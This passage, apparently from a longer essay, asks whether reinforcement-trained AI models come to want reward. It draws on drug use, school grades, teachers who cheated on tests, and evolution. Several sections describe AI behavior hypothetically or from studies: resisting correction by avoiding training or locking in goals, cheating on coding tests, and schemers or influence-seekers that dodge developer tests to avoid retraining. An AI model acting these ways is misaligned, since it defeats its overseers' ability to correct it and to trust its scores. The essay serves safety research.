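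People also sometimes misjudge the consequences of pursuing a reward, or ignore them. Young people in southern Spain interviewed for *Consumption of Substances in Nightlife Settings* gave experimentation as the main reason for starting to use alcohol, tobacco or cannabis. One who smoked with friends said, "it's not like I'm going to get addicted." People like this may care about their futures as much as anyone, but they underestimate how much the drug could change them. Others give in even though they expect to regret it.

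### Trying it and stopping

A person may not need foresight to resist a drug. An online commenter, peligrietzer, imagined someone who studies math every evening and, knowing little about ketamine, takes some before one session. They have a good time but can't do the math. The reward strengthens the habit of taking ketamine before studying, but the person also learns that ketamine ruins their studying. If they care enough about math, they won't take it again.

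This explanation fits the fact that most people who try cocaine don't become dependent on it. It works only if a single reward changes a person too little to override their other desires. In the blueberry table, an agent with a 1-in-100 chance of taking the blueberry changes too much on its first try to meet this condition. The commenter also proposed a test in which a game rewards an agent for jumping high, then offers potions that weaken its jump but multiply its reward. The commenter predicted that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them, but had not run the experiment when later asked about the results.

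### People often want their desires to change

Byrnes acknowledges that people often welcome changes to their desires. They aren't generally wary of falling in love or going to college, though both can change what a person wants. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that reversed, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. People also tend to describe the changes of a lifetime as becoming older and wiser, though Byrnes notes that they may be making the best of something they can't prevent.

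In his view, protecting a desire matters most when it is about the distant future. Someone halfway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war would turn down a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. Protecting a taste for chocolate matters less, because satisfying it doesn't take a long project.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that planning AIs would by default protect their goals much more consistently than people do. He thinks people's views about which desires they should have come mostly from wanting approval. If he is right, many people may refuse heroin because they and their friends would look down on an addict, and their refusal is weak evidence about what an AI indifferent to approval would do. Such an AI might still avoid wireheading, but we would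 have to infer that from the logic of planning rather than from human behavior.

### Who chooses what an AI experiences?

An adult can usually stay away from a drug, but an AI in training doesn't choose its own tasks. Developers decide which mazes it enters and how much randomness goes into its choices. They can also show it what to do. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that training on example answers quickly restored abilities their models had avoided using.

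Developers can also use this control to protect an AI. Turner suggested keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. Until then, the AI doesn't press the button because developers prevent it, rather than because of its own goals.

Turner also imagined a kidnapper who ties someone to a chair and stimulates their reward system to make them an addict. In principle, the victim could vividly imagine saving a puppy, so that the stimulation strengthened their kindness instead. Turner doubted that people could control their own learning this thoroughly, but thought an AI might be able to influence its training in a similar way.

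Avoidance also works only if the agent can stay away from the tempting reward. Cocaine is easy to separate from the rest of life, but a flawed grader may not be. A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that an AI trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater wants to hear. Reward and task would then diverge in nearly every answer, and the AI could not avoid the problem by exploring less. Byrnes replied that training doesn't always produce the policy with slightly higher reward, because other features of the training can favor a different one. That is true, but then those features would be protecting the AI, rather than its own foresight.

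### Bad goals are protected too

This mechanism can protect bad goals as well as good ones. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between following one's current values and learning new ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate the learning. A trash robot that had learned to throw away everything on the floor, including people's keys, might avoid the lessons that would correct it. Byrnes says that whether deliberate incomplete exploration is good depends on whether the programmer likes the AI's desires. He is glad that AIs may be able to avoid wireheading, but very unhappy that they might lock in their values too early.

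The outcome would depend on which desires the AI acquired first, and details of its training or even chance could determine that. Byrnes notes that this makes the AI harder to predict than one that maximizes reward, since developers of a reward maximizer can at least study the reward function and ask what would score highly.

An agent might even seek reward to protect a different goal. If training discards whole policies that score badly, an agent that loves raspberries should eat the rewarded blueberry, because a high score lets it survive and pick raspberries later. It should avoid the blueberry only if the reward would strengthen its taste for blueberries. Byrnes compared training that discards low-scoring policies to evolution, and training that changes particular desires to learning within a lifetime. He placed methods that update a network after each complete attempt closer to evolution,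 and many policy gradient methods work this way. Under those methods, an AI that wanted to keep its goals could have a reason to pursue reward.

An AI that already wanted reward for its own sake would have the same reason to protect that desire. If developers tried to train it to care about the task instead, it could avoid the experiences that would change what it wants, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes.

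## What do grades and prizes do to human learners?

At school and at work, someone else scores the learner's performance, and the learner usually knows what earns a high score. In that respect, a teacher is more like the grader in AI training than a drug or an electrode is, because drugs and electrodes act on the brain without anyone judging what the person has done.

A grade is an event in the world, like a slice of pizza, which a pupil's brain may or may not find rewarding. It isn't the signal that trains the brain. A pupil who chases grades has therefore learned to want something in the world, which fits premise A3. To a teacher, though, a pupil who would happily take an A without learning anything looks much like a reward-seeking AI.

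### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when a person acts to get a separate result, such as pay, and intrinsic when a person does the activity for its own sake. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), older theories that explained behavior by outside reinforcement had trouble explaining play and exploration, which people and animals take up without any outside reward. Enjoyable play presumably still produces reward in the brain, so intrinsic motivation still involves reward in that sense.

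The two kinds of motivation can occur together. Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005) point out that many children do a school task both because it interests them and because it will please the teacher or earn a good grade. The experiments below test what happens to that interest once someone adds a prize.

### Paying for puzzles and drawings

In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci had 24 college students work on a block puzzle over three sessions. In the second session, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During each session he left the room for eight minutes, and the students could read magazines or keep working on the puzzle. The table shows how many seconds of this break they spent on the puzzle.

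| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 only | 248 | 314 | 199 |
| Never paid | 214 | 206 | 242 |

The paid students worked more while they were being paid and less once the money stopped. With 12 students in each group, the drop could easily be due to chance, but the design became standard.

In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. They promised one group a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon if they drew pictures. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third group got nothing. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the markers out during free play, and observers recorded how much of the time each child spent drawing.

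| | Children | Free time spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 18 | 8.6% |
| Surprised with a certificate | 18 | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 15 | 16.7% |

The children who had been promised a certificate drew about half as much as the others. The pictures they made during the experiment were also worse, averaging 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the children who got a certificate as a surprise and 2.7 for those who got nothing.

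Lepper and his coauthors called this overjustification. They proposed that people partly infer their own motives from their circumstances, so a child who draws for a promised certificate concludes that the certificate was the reason and sees little point in drawing without one.

The experiment measured only a loss of interest in drawing. This looks like reward-seeking, but a child could lose interest in drawing without becoming any keener on prizes. The researchers didn't check whether the children had started looking for certificates elsewhere. They also didn't offer the children a certificate for doing nothing, which would have been closer to Turner's test.

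The children who got a surprise certificate are the most useful group for thinking about AI. They got the same certificate for the same activity as the children who were promised one, but they went on drawing, so the promise must have made the other children draw less. A network trained by the simplest policy gradient method is in a similar position to the surprised children, because it has no information about the reward before it acts. A language model that can work out how its answer will be scored is more like the children who were promised a certificate. The comparison is loose because the children were surprised only once, and a child who got a certificate after every drawing would soon expect it.

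### Two readings of a hundred experiments

By the 1990s there were about a hundred such experiments, and psychologists disagreed about what they added up to. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 of them in a 1999 meta-analysis. They measured each effect as a standardized difference:

d = (average of the rewarded group − average of the unrewarded group) / standard deviation

A d of −0.40 means that the typical rewarded person scored lower than about two-thirds of the unrewarded group.

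| Reward | Effect on time spent in a free period | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Prize for doing the task at all | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Prize for completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Prize for doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.01 |

Unexpected prizes had almost no effect on free time (+0.01), in line with the preschool study. Prizes tended to do more harm to children than to college students.

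Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a more favorable conclusion in 1994 from about 100 studies, and critics accused them of asking the wrong question and leaving out important experiments. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, replied that they had found only one negative effect, which occurs when students are promised a tangible reward regardless of how well they perform. Even then, they wrote, students who stop getting the reward like the work as much as other students do and spend only slightly less free time on it.

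Both sides find that praise helps, that surprise prizes do no harm, and that a promised prize for merely taking part in something enjoyable reduces the time people later spend on it. They mainly disagree about prizes for doing well. Deci and his coauthors found that these also reduced the time people later spent on the activity, while Cameron and Pierce found no evidence of harm in ten studies. Part of the disagreement is about how to classify studies. Cameron and Pierce complained that another meta-analysis, which had found harm, counted seven studies as rewarding good performance when six of them had only rewarded doing the task.

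The disputed category matters most for AI because graders usually reward good answers rather than mere participation. The evidence that such rewards do lasting harm to people is weak, since even Deci and his coauthors found essentially no effect on how interesting people said the task was. The experiments are also narrow. Few people enjoy their jobs or homework as much as the preschoolers enjoyed drawing with markers, and *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that virtually all the experiments test persistence at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing.

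### More work or better work

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, studied how well people perform rather than what they do after the rewards stop. They combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sports, totalling more than 212,000 people, and added estimates of the effect of money from an earlier meta-analysis. The table shows how strongly each kind of motivation predicted performance with the other held constant. A weight of 0.33 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor goes with a rise of a third of a standard deviation in performance.

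| | Intrinsic motivation | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of work | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Quality of work | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Incentives predicted how much people did, such as how many boxes they assembled, but hardly predicted how well they did it. Enjoyment predicted both. Much of this evidence is correlational, and people may enjoy a task because they are good at it, so these results probably overstate how much enjoyment improves performance.

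Cerasoli and colleagues also distinguished incentives tied directly to the measured performance from those tied to it only loosely. Enjoyment predicted performance less well under direct incentives (a correlation of 0.30) than under indirect ones (0.45). Across studies, people reported much less intrinsic motivation when the incentives were direct. But employers may use direct incentives mostly for dull work, so the incentives may not have caused the lack of enjoyment.

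These results mostly fit the modest view that rewards change people's effort while the rewards last. People who assemble more boxes for a bonus don't necessarily care about bonuses for their own sake, and they may care no more about the boxes than before. The evidence for something closer to reward-seeking comes from classrooms, where pupils seem to become preoccupied with the score itself.

### Grades and comments

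*Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler and Nisan, 1986) reports an experiment that assigned nine classes of sixth graders (261 pupils) to receive grades, written comments or no feedback on two interesting tasks. When the pupils explained why they had made an effort, 27% of those who got grades mentioned wanting to avoid doing poorly, compared with 9% of those who got comments and 10% of those who got no feedback.

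Butler and Nisan also asked the pupils what feedback they wanted in future. Of the graded pupils, 21% wanted to keep getting grades and 79% wanted comments. Of the pupils who already got comments, 86% wanted to keep getting them. So grades changed what pupils worked for without making most of them want grades.

*Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler, 1988) compared pupils who got grades, comments, or both. Pupils who got only comments generally stayed interested and did well, but adding a grade largely canceled the benefit. If pupils had wanted above all to improve, the grade should have done no harm, because the comment still told them how. High achievers who got grades tended to stay interested, perhaps because the grades were pleasant to read. The usual interpretation is that pupils looked at the grade and paid little attention to the comment. That is plausible, but the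 twelve classes took part as whole classes, so differences between them could explain some of the result.

What the pupils wanted from the grades is less clear. In Butler's *Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation*, a 1987 experiment with 200 pupils, grades and standardized praise both led pupils to focus on how able they looked compared with others, while individual comments kept them focused on the task. A pupil who focuses on looking able wants the grade as proof of being clever. That is instrumental reward-seeking, if it is reward-seeking at all, and it would stop if nobody cared about grades.

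### Teachers who changed the answers

High student scores on standardized tests can also earn teachers money or save their jobs. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, teachers in California could get up to $25,000 in merit pay for large gains, and in some other states whole school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results.

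The economists Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for cheating in the Chicago public schools. A teacher who fills in answers after the test leaves traces, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The class's scores also tend to jump in one year and fall back in the next, because the pupils never learned the material. From these two kinds of evidence, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

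To check their method for detecting cheating by teachers, Jacob and Levitt had more than 100 classrooms retested in spring 2002. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged. Classes picked at random kept their gains, as did classes with large gains that the method had classified as honest. This is strong evidence that the method finds real cheating, though it doesn't show how much cheating the method misses.

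A teacher who drills pupils on old test questions is doing something like specification gaming, since the pupils still answer the questions. A teacher who erases wrong answers goes further and gets the score without the work that was supposed to produce it. This is the clearest case here of people choosing reward over the task, so it supports premise F2. But the cheating teachers presumably wanted to keep their jobs or get a bonus, and didn't value high scores for their own sake. At least 4 to 5% is also far short of a majority of teachers, although many of the others may have been honest only because they feared getting caught.

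### Did the rat farmers already want money?

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) explicitly compared AI with people in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a study of a model that cheated on coding tasks. They cited Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid people for every rat tail they handed in. People began to farm rats, and the city ended up with more of them. The researchers argued that since people exploit loopholes too, making models more intelligent is unlikely to solve the problem.

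Turner, posting as TurnTrout, liked the research overall but objected to comparing the model to rat farmers, who already wanted money. He argued that a model doesn't start out wanting reward and that reward just updates it. The model cheats because cheating came before high reward in training, and it can do so without having any view about reward.

The two kinds of cheat can behave the same way while the scoring continues, but they should behave differently when it stops. A farmer who hears that the city has ended the payments has no reason to breed more rats. A model whose behavior was shaped by reward, but which doesn't seek reward, would keep writing code that recognizes the tests even when it had good reason to believe that nobody was scoring it. Researchers can test this prediction, which follows from Turner's objection, by changing what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark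 and colleagues later did with o3.

Turner also cited the OpenAI team's monitoring, which searched its model's written reasoning for signs that the model was thinking about its own training, such as the words "reward functions." The search flagged only a few hundred samples over the whole training run, and most were false alarms. In the excerpts the team published, the model wrote that a task might look odd because it was "in training," but didn't mention reward. This is weak evidence for Turner's view, since a model can pursue something without writing about it. One person who replied to Turner agreed that the examples fell far short of showing that AIs want reward, and asked for many more transcripts from several models and settings.

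Turner is right about where the motive comes from. The preschoolers, the graded pupils and the Chicago teachers all had reasons to care about their prizes or scores before the experiment or test began. Cerasoli and colleagues say that an incentive motivates people only if they think it will help them get other things they value. A model can't use the reward it gets in training to obtain anything else, so the reward would matter to it only if it already cared about how training changed it.

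But nobody is born wanting money, either. Children come to want it after learning what it can buy. So a learner can come to strongly want a score, provided the score reliably leads to things the learner wants. Turner's objection leaves open whether a model's situation ever meets that condition.

The objection also does little to weaken the OpenAI team's conclusion that greater intelligence won't cure cheating. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether the model wants reward, because a more capable model will find more loopholes either way, and training will reinforce its use of any that score well. The rat farmers are still a reasonable warning that intelligence doesn't prevent cheating, though they are a poor guide to why a model cheats.

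### Promising a language model $1,000

The distinction between a learner that already wants money and one that doesn't is less clear for language models, because they are trained on so much text by people who want it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary human incentives affect them. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 1,305 tasks, such as explaining code and counting to a billion. Each model rated its motivation for each task from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, it did the task or chose between two tasks.

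The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers asked twice, and predicted behavior. When a model consistently chose one task over another, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. Higher ratings also correlated with better answers (0.33 to 0.41).

The researchers then added a sentence to the start of a task. One version promised a $1,000 reward for success, and another said the task was probably too hard and "there is no point in trying hard." The promise raised the models' stated motivation and made them more likely to choose that task over another, but its effects on effort and quality varied by model. Threatening to take money away generally worked better than promising it, as it often does with people. Saying that effort was pointless lowered stated motivation and made the answers worse.

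Some of these results may have a simpler explanation than motivation. The models gave low ratings to tasks they couldn't or shouldn't do, so the link between ratings and quality may partly reflect their ability to predict which tasks they can do well. A model told that there is no point in trying hard may also treat that as an instruction to answer briefly. The choice test is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the researchers stopped each model after it chose a task and before it began.

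Even without these problems, the study couldn't show that the models seek reward in Turner's sense. The $1,000 existed only as text in a prompt, so no model could collect or spend it, and it had no connection to the number used to train the models. The researchers always attached the money to a task, so no model could choose the money without the work. Each experiment also ran in a fresh session and left the model's parameters unchanged, so the study can't show whether repeated rewards would make a model lose interest in a task, as a promised certificate did with preschoolers.

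The study shows that a promise of payment can influence what a language model chooses. Nahum and colleagues leave open whether this comes from pretraining or later training. Pretraining seems the more likely source, because the models' ratings resembled human motives even where people expected them not to. For example, people thought that volunteering at an animal shelter would motivate a human but not an AI, but the models rated it highly.

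If so, a language model is already disposed to work for a promised reward when reinforcement learning begins. Training would still have to connect that disposition to the grader's score, and a model's response to an imaginary $1,000 is weak evidence of how often that happens.

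## Does evolution's failure to make people seek fitness tell us anything about reward?

Pupils know about their grades and can decide how much to care about them. Natural selection also works like scoring, but until recently people didn't know about the score. Selection favors genes that leave more copies than their rivals. An organism's inclusive fitness is its success at spreading its genes, counting both its own offspring and the extra offspring that relatives have because of its help.

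Selection shaped human ancestors for billions of years, yet few people try to maximize their fitness. Couples who could raise another child use contraception. A healthy man could father dozens of children through sperm banks with little effort, but few men are interested, and few women long to donate eggs. So a process can select strongly for something without producing creatures that want it.

### One example, two conclusions

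Turner used this example to argue against the common inference that a well-trained network will want reward because reinforcement learning selects for networks that get high reward. By the same reasoning, evolution would have made people want inclusive fitness. Since people mostly don't, selection for reward isn't enough to show that a network will seek it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the same example to argue that advanced AI will have goals its developers didn't intend. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky described human evolution as the only known case of training a general intelligence, and noted that it did not produce minds that pursue what it selected for. Soares pointed out that early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction,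 they invented condoms rather than starting to do these things for the sake of their genes. The pair's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the example of artificial sweeteners, which satisfy a taste for sugar but supply almost none of its energy.

Both conclusions could be true, since a network might want neither reward nor what its developers intended, but they need different amounts of evidence. Turner needs only one counterexample to an inference that is supposed to hold in general. Yudkowsky and Soares are making a forecast, so they need evolution to resemble AI training in the relevant ways. Turner has criticized such forecasts for drawing strong conclusions from a loose analogy.

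A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, objects that engineers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do them. This is a good reason to expect trained networks to perform well under conditions like those in training, but it is weaker evidence about what the networks want, because early humans reproduced successfully without wanting to spread their genes.

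### Do people want something close to fitness?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has objected that people do want something close to fitness, namely children and grandchildren who do well. The AI writer Jacob Cannell made a similar point about an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his family. The Sumerian could not have wanted "inclusive fitness" by that name, which biologists introduced only in 1964, but he wanted much the same thing. Some men also go to great lengths to donate sperm, even without pay.

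*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, posting as So8res, 2022) agrees that people love their children but denies that this amounts to wanting fitness. If your children could move their minds into computers and leave their DNA behind, you probably wouldn't think that this destroyed almost everything valuable about them. Almost everyone would also refuse an offer to be killed and have their atoms used to build a being that would spread their genes as effectively as possible, but a person who wanted only fitness would gladly accept.

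Like the choice between pizza and its pleasure, these thought experiments separate two things that normally go together. They are persuasive evidence that fitness is not most people's main aim, and the shortage of eager sperm donors also suggests this. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with Cannell, the writer TekhneMakre adds that the thought of a future humanity made up only of one's own copies is revolting.

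Christiano's objection still affects how much we can conclude from Turner's argument. If a network related to reward the way parents relate to fitness, it might want something that nearly always comes with reward, such as a grader's approval. It would ordinarily behave much like a reward-seeker, and only an unusual choice would reveal the difference.

### Eight billion people

Cannell's main objection is that human evolution was a success. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, and puts humans more than 10,000 times ahead of a typical great ape species. On this view, it doesn't matter that many individuals leave no children, because natural selection works by trying many variants, most of which fail. If intelligence had regularly led species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier civilizations whose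 builders died out.

TekhneMakre replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than noncarriers, but cuts everyone's offspring by 20% once the whole population has it. The gene spreads because carriers always have more offspring than noncarriers, and the population ends up with 16% fewer offspring than before (1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84). Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups, which can eliminate populations that such genes harm. TekhneMakre thought that nearly all the selection that produced humans had happened within the species.

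Even if Cannell is right about group selection, a large population doesn't show that people want fitness, just as a high score doesn't show that a network wants reward. During the dialogue, TekhneMakre gave up the claim that evolution has goals that humans could betray, but kept the narrower claim that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced planners that pursue another. Turner's argument depends only on the narrower claim.

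Cannell's evidence weakens the most pessimistic use of the analogy. Human drives differ from fitness, but so far acting on them has produced an enormous number of copies of human genes. TekhneMakre thinks this won't last, because people value technology for what it lets them do and may eventually use it to replace DNA. Cannell fairly objects that this is a prediction and hasn't happened yet, but a prediction based on what people say they want is still some evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares are also mainly worried about what happens once an AI has far more power than it had in training.

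### Did evolution select for fitness at all?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala disputes the first step of the argument. His example is the peppered moth, whose dark form spread in England when factory soot blackened its resting places. Suppose 1% of a light moth's 300 offspring survive to breed, which gives it a fitness of 3. If dark coloring raises survival to 1.33%, a dark moth has a fitness of 4. If the two forms started in equal numbers, dark moths would make up 88% of the population after seven generations. When pollution fell, the light form regained the advantage.

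Now suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths, each carrying two copies of a color gene. The breeder lets all the pale moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones, and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the result is as follows.

| Version of the gene | Copies before | Copies passed on | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
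| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder was selecting for pale wings. The fitness figures describe how strongly the breeder favored them, and it would be odd to say the breeder was selecting for fitness. Sotala argues that the same holds when birds do the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this, arguing that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions, including inclusive fitness.

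Selection doesn't even consistently raise average fitness. If a few bushes evolve trunks, they can shade their neighbors and take more of the light. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and have less energy left for fruit, so they produce fewer offspring than the bushes did.

Sotala concludes that people mostly still pursue what selection favored, such as sex, children, status and good stories. Forager parents limited their families by infanticide or neglect long before modern contraception. In a 2022 survey Sotala cites, 78% of people either had children or wanted them. On this view, a childless adult gives more weight to some of the desires evolution produced and less to others.

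One critic replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. The critic also asked why men who know about sperm banks don't use them to have hundreds of children. Sotala answered that early humans had no sperm banks, so selection could not have favored donating to them. That is a good explanation, but it supports Turner's point. People have the particular desires that raised fitness in the past, and they don't adopt new behavior just because it would raise their fitness now.

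Even if fitness is only a description of selection, reward could be something an agent wants. One can argue that reward also only describes selection, because in the policy gradient formula it scales a change to the network, much as fitness describes how fast a gene spreads. But biologists calculate fitness by counting who reproduced, whereas a grader produces a reward before the network changes. The reward is a number in a computer that an agent could learn about and try to raise.

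Sotala also expects AI to generalize better than people did, because developers can keep rewarding the same thing, whereas what evolution favored kept changing. This is reassuring only if developers reward what they intend to. If a grader makes the same mistakes throughout training, consistent rewards could equally teach the network to satisfy the grader.

### Evolution chose the learning rules

Pope's basic objection is that evolution has two levels, since genes only set up the learning that gives people their values, whereas AI training changes the network directly. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* matches the parts of the two processes as follows:

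| | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Network activity |

Reinforcement learning works on the middle row, as experience does in a person, whereas evolution works on the top row. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, illustrated how much learning happens between one evolutionary change and the next. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection then changes the mix of genes slightly, and the next generation starts learning again. If an infant begins to enjoy the wrong things, evolution can't correct this during the infant's lifetime.

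Pope points out that modern people grew up in the modern world and learned their values there. Compared with ancestral people, they are more like a second network trained from scratch, with similar code but different data. Yudkowsky's argument instead treats early humans as a system in training and modern humans as the same system after release, when its behavior changed. We would expect two separately trained networks to differ more than one network does when it moves to a new setting, so the gap between ancestral and modern behavior probably overstates how far an AI would change after training.

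Yudkowsky's example is ice cream, which modern people love even though early humans never ate anything that combined so much sugar, fat and salt. Pope's explanation is that evolution built reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat, so eating ice cream makes a person more likely to seek it out again. This explanation doesn't require any mysterious failure of training. Pope advises AI developers not to reward bad actions, but admits that this is hard when the grader is itself a trained model whose flaws nobody fully knows.

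This account of ice cream is convincing, but it describes a person pursuing what triggers a reward circuit, which is closer to reward-seeking than a parent's love for a child is. Pope's objection therefore weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case, but it also weakens Turner's somewhat. If learning within a lifetime is better evidence about AI than evolution is, people's failure to seek fitness is a weak reason to expect networks not to seek reward. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in judging how AI values form and evolution about 4%. He later moved much of the total to results from machine learning.

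Pope has a better example for Turner's side that doesn't rely on evolution. The visual system spends a lifetime learning to predict what the eyes will see next, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make their predictions more accurate. This suggests that a learner can improve at something throughout its life without wanting to do it. Pope later qualified the example, since the brain may reward some kinds of predictability, and the signal that trains vision isn't a reward for acting well in any case.

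Some of Pope's critics think that AI training also has two levels, because a language model can learn from the text in front of it without any change to its parameters. They compare training to evolution, and the model's work on one long problem to a lifetime. This comparison has become more plausible as models reason at greater length. But a model starts each problem with detailed knowledge and habits that it got directly from training, whereas a newborn inherits none of its parents' learning. Pope's distinction is therefore less sharp for modern AI than it appears in the table, but it still holds for most of what a model knows.

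### No ancestor could think about fitness

Pope also explains why evolution had almost no chance of producing people who sought inclusive fitness. Early humans knew about food, pain and their children, but none of them had the idea of spreading copies of their genes. Natural selection can act only on differences between individuals. For a measurable trait, breeders use this rule:

change in the next generation = heritability × (average of the parents − average of the population)

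Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes. If the people who have children are on average 2 cm taller than the population, and the heritability of height is 0.8, their children will be on average about 1.6 cm taller than the previous generation. But if nobody has any tendency to value inclusive fitness, parents can't differ from the population in that tendency, so selection can't increase it, however useful it would be.

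*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues quoted in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, makes a related argument about how much information genes would have to supply. A baby can learn what food and pain are from its senses, so its genes need to supply only a little to make it care about them. But nothing early humans saw or felt revealed that DNA exists, so to make people seek fitness, the genome would have had to carry a model of DNA and of everything that affects its spread. Turner's point about pizza applies here too, since reward can't strengthen thoughts about fitness that nobody has.

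Most modern people who learn about fitness still don't pursue it, but this is weak evidence about what selection does to creatures that understand what it selects for. People usually learn about fitness at school, long after they have come to love particular people and activities, and the brain doesn't reward them for thinking about gene copies. A taste for maximizing fitness has also had very few generations to spread. One critic of Sotala expects that if sperm banks lasted for many thousands of years, men would gradually evolve a strong urge to use them.

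Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that help a model score well. Training also has to supply less information, because the network only has to connect an existing idea to its choices rather than build the idea from nothing. This doesn't show that the connection will form, but it does mean that the best explanation of why evolution failed to make people seek fitness doesn't apply to these models.

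Pope draws an optimistic conclusion from the same difference. AIs will have a concept of human values during training, so developers can try to attach the AIs' motives to it, which evolution could not do with fitness. That seems right, but AIs will also have a concept of reward for the same reason. Evolution doesn't give us evidence about which concept training would favor, because our ancestors had neither.

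### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to think about that choice. The model starts from small computations inside a network that influence its behavior, such as one that makes a robot reach for trash when it sees some. Training gives a computation more influence if it leads to behavior that training favors. Mallen calls a computation "fit" to the extent that the behavior it produces causes it to keep influencing the AI after release.

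Suppose developers train a coding agent with a reward that adds the number of tests passed to another model's rating of the code. An agent that only wanted to write correct code would do well, but it would lose reward whenever a test was wrong. Mallen describes three kinds of motivation that could earn the most reward possible.

| | What the AI wants | Why it scores well | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
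| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or continued influence over the AI's behavior | It aims at selection or at something that directly causes it | Probably keeps doing whatever gets rewarded or selected |
| Schemer | Something in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips | It needs to get through training to gain power | Probably seeks power |
| Kludge | A mixture, such as passing tests and pleasing raters | The mixture happens to fit the training tasks | Depends on the mixture |

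A reward-seeker is one kind of fitness-seeker. Another kind, the influence-seeker, wants its own motives to go on controlling the AI. The two would respond differently if developers credibly offered a high reward for harmful behavior to see which models would take it. The reward-seeker would accept even if it knew that developers would then train the tendency away, while the influence-seeker would refuse so that it isn't discovered. For this reason, Mallen thinks pure reward-seekers are no longer the fittest once developers test their models and retrain the ones they dislike.

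A motive's influence depends on where it starts as well as on its fitness. Mallen compares the model to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the starting odds and the evidence. Suppose the intended motive starts with ten times as much influence as reward-seeking, but reward-seeking gains 1% on it with every update. They would be equal after about 231 updates, because 1.01²³¹ is about 10. After 1,000 updates, reward-seeking would be ahead by about 2,100 to 1. But if the two motives led to the same behavior throughout training, neither would gain on the other, and the intended motive would keep its tenfold lead.

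Selection in real training is weaker than this arithmetic implies. Mallen notes that much of current models' behavior still comes from pretraining, and that many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have scored well. The starting advantages also favor different motivations. Reward-seeking is a simple motive that works across many tasks, which may make it easier to learn. There are more ways to be a schemer, because a schemer could have any of a vast number of long-term goals. A mixture of habits might be favored because following a habit takes less computation than working out what will be rewarded.

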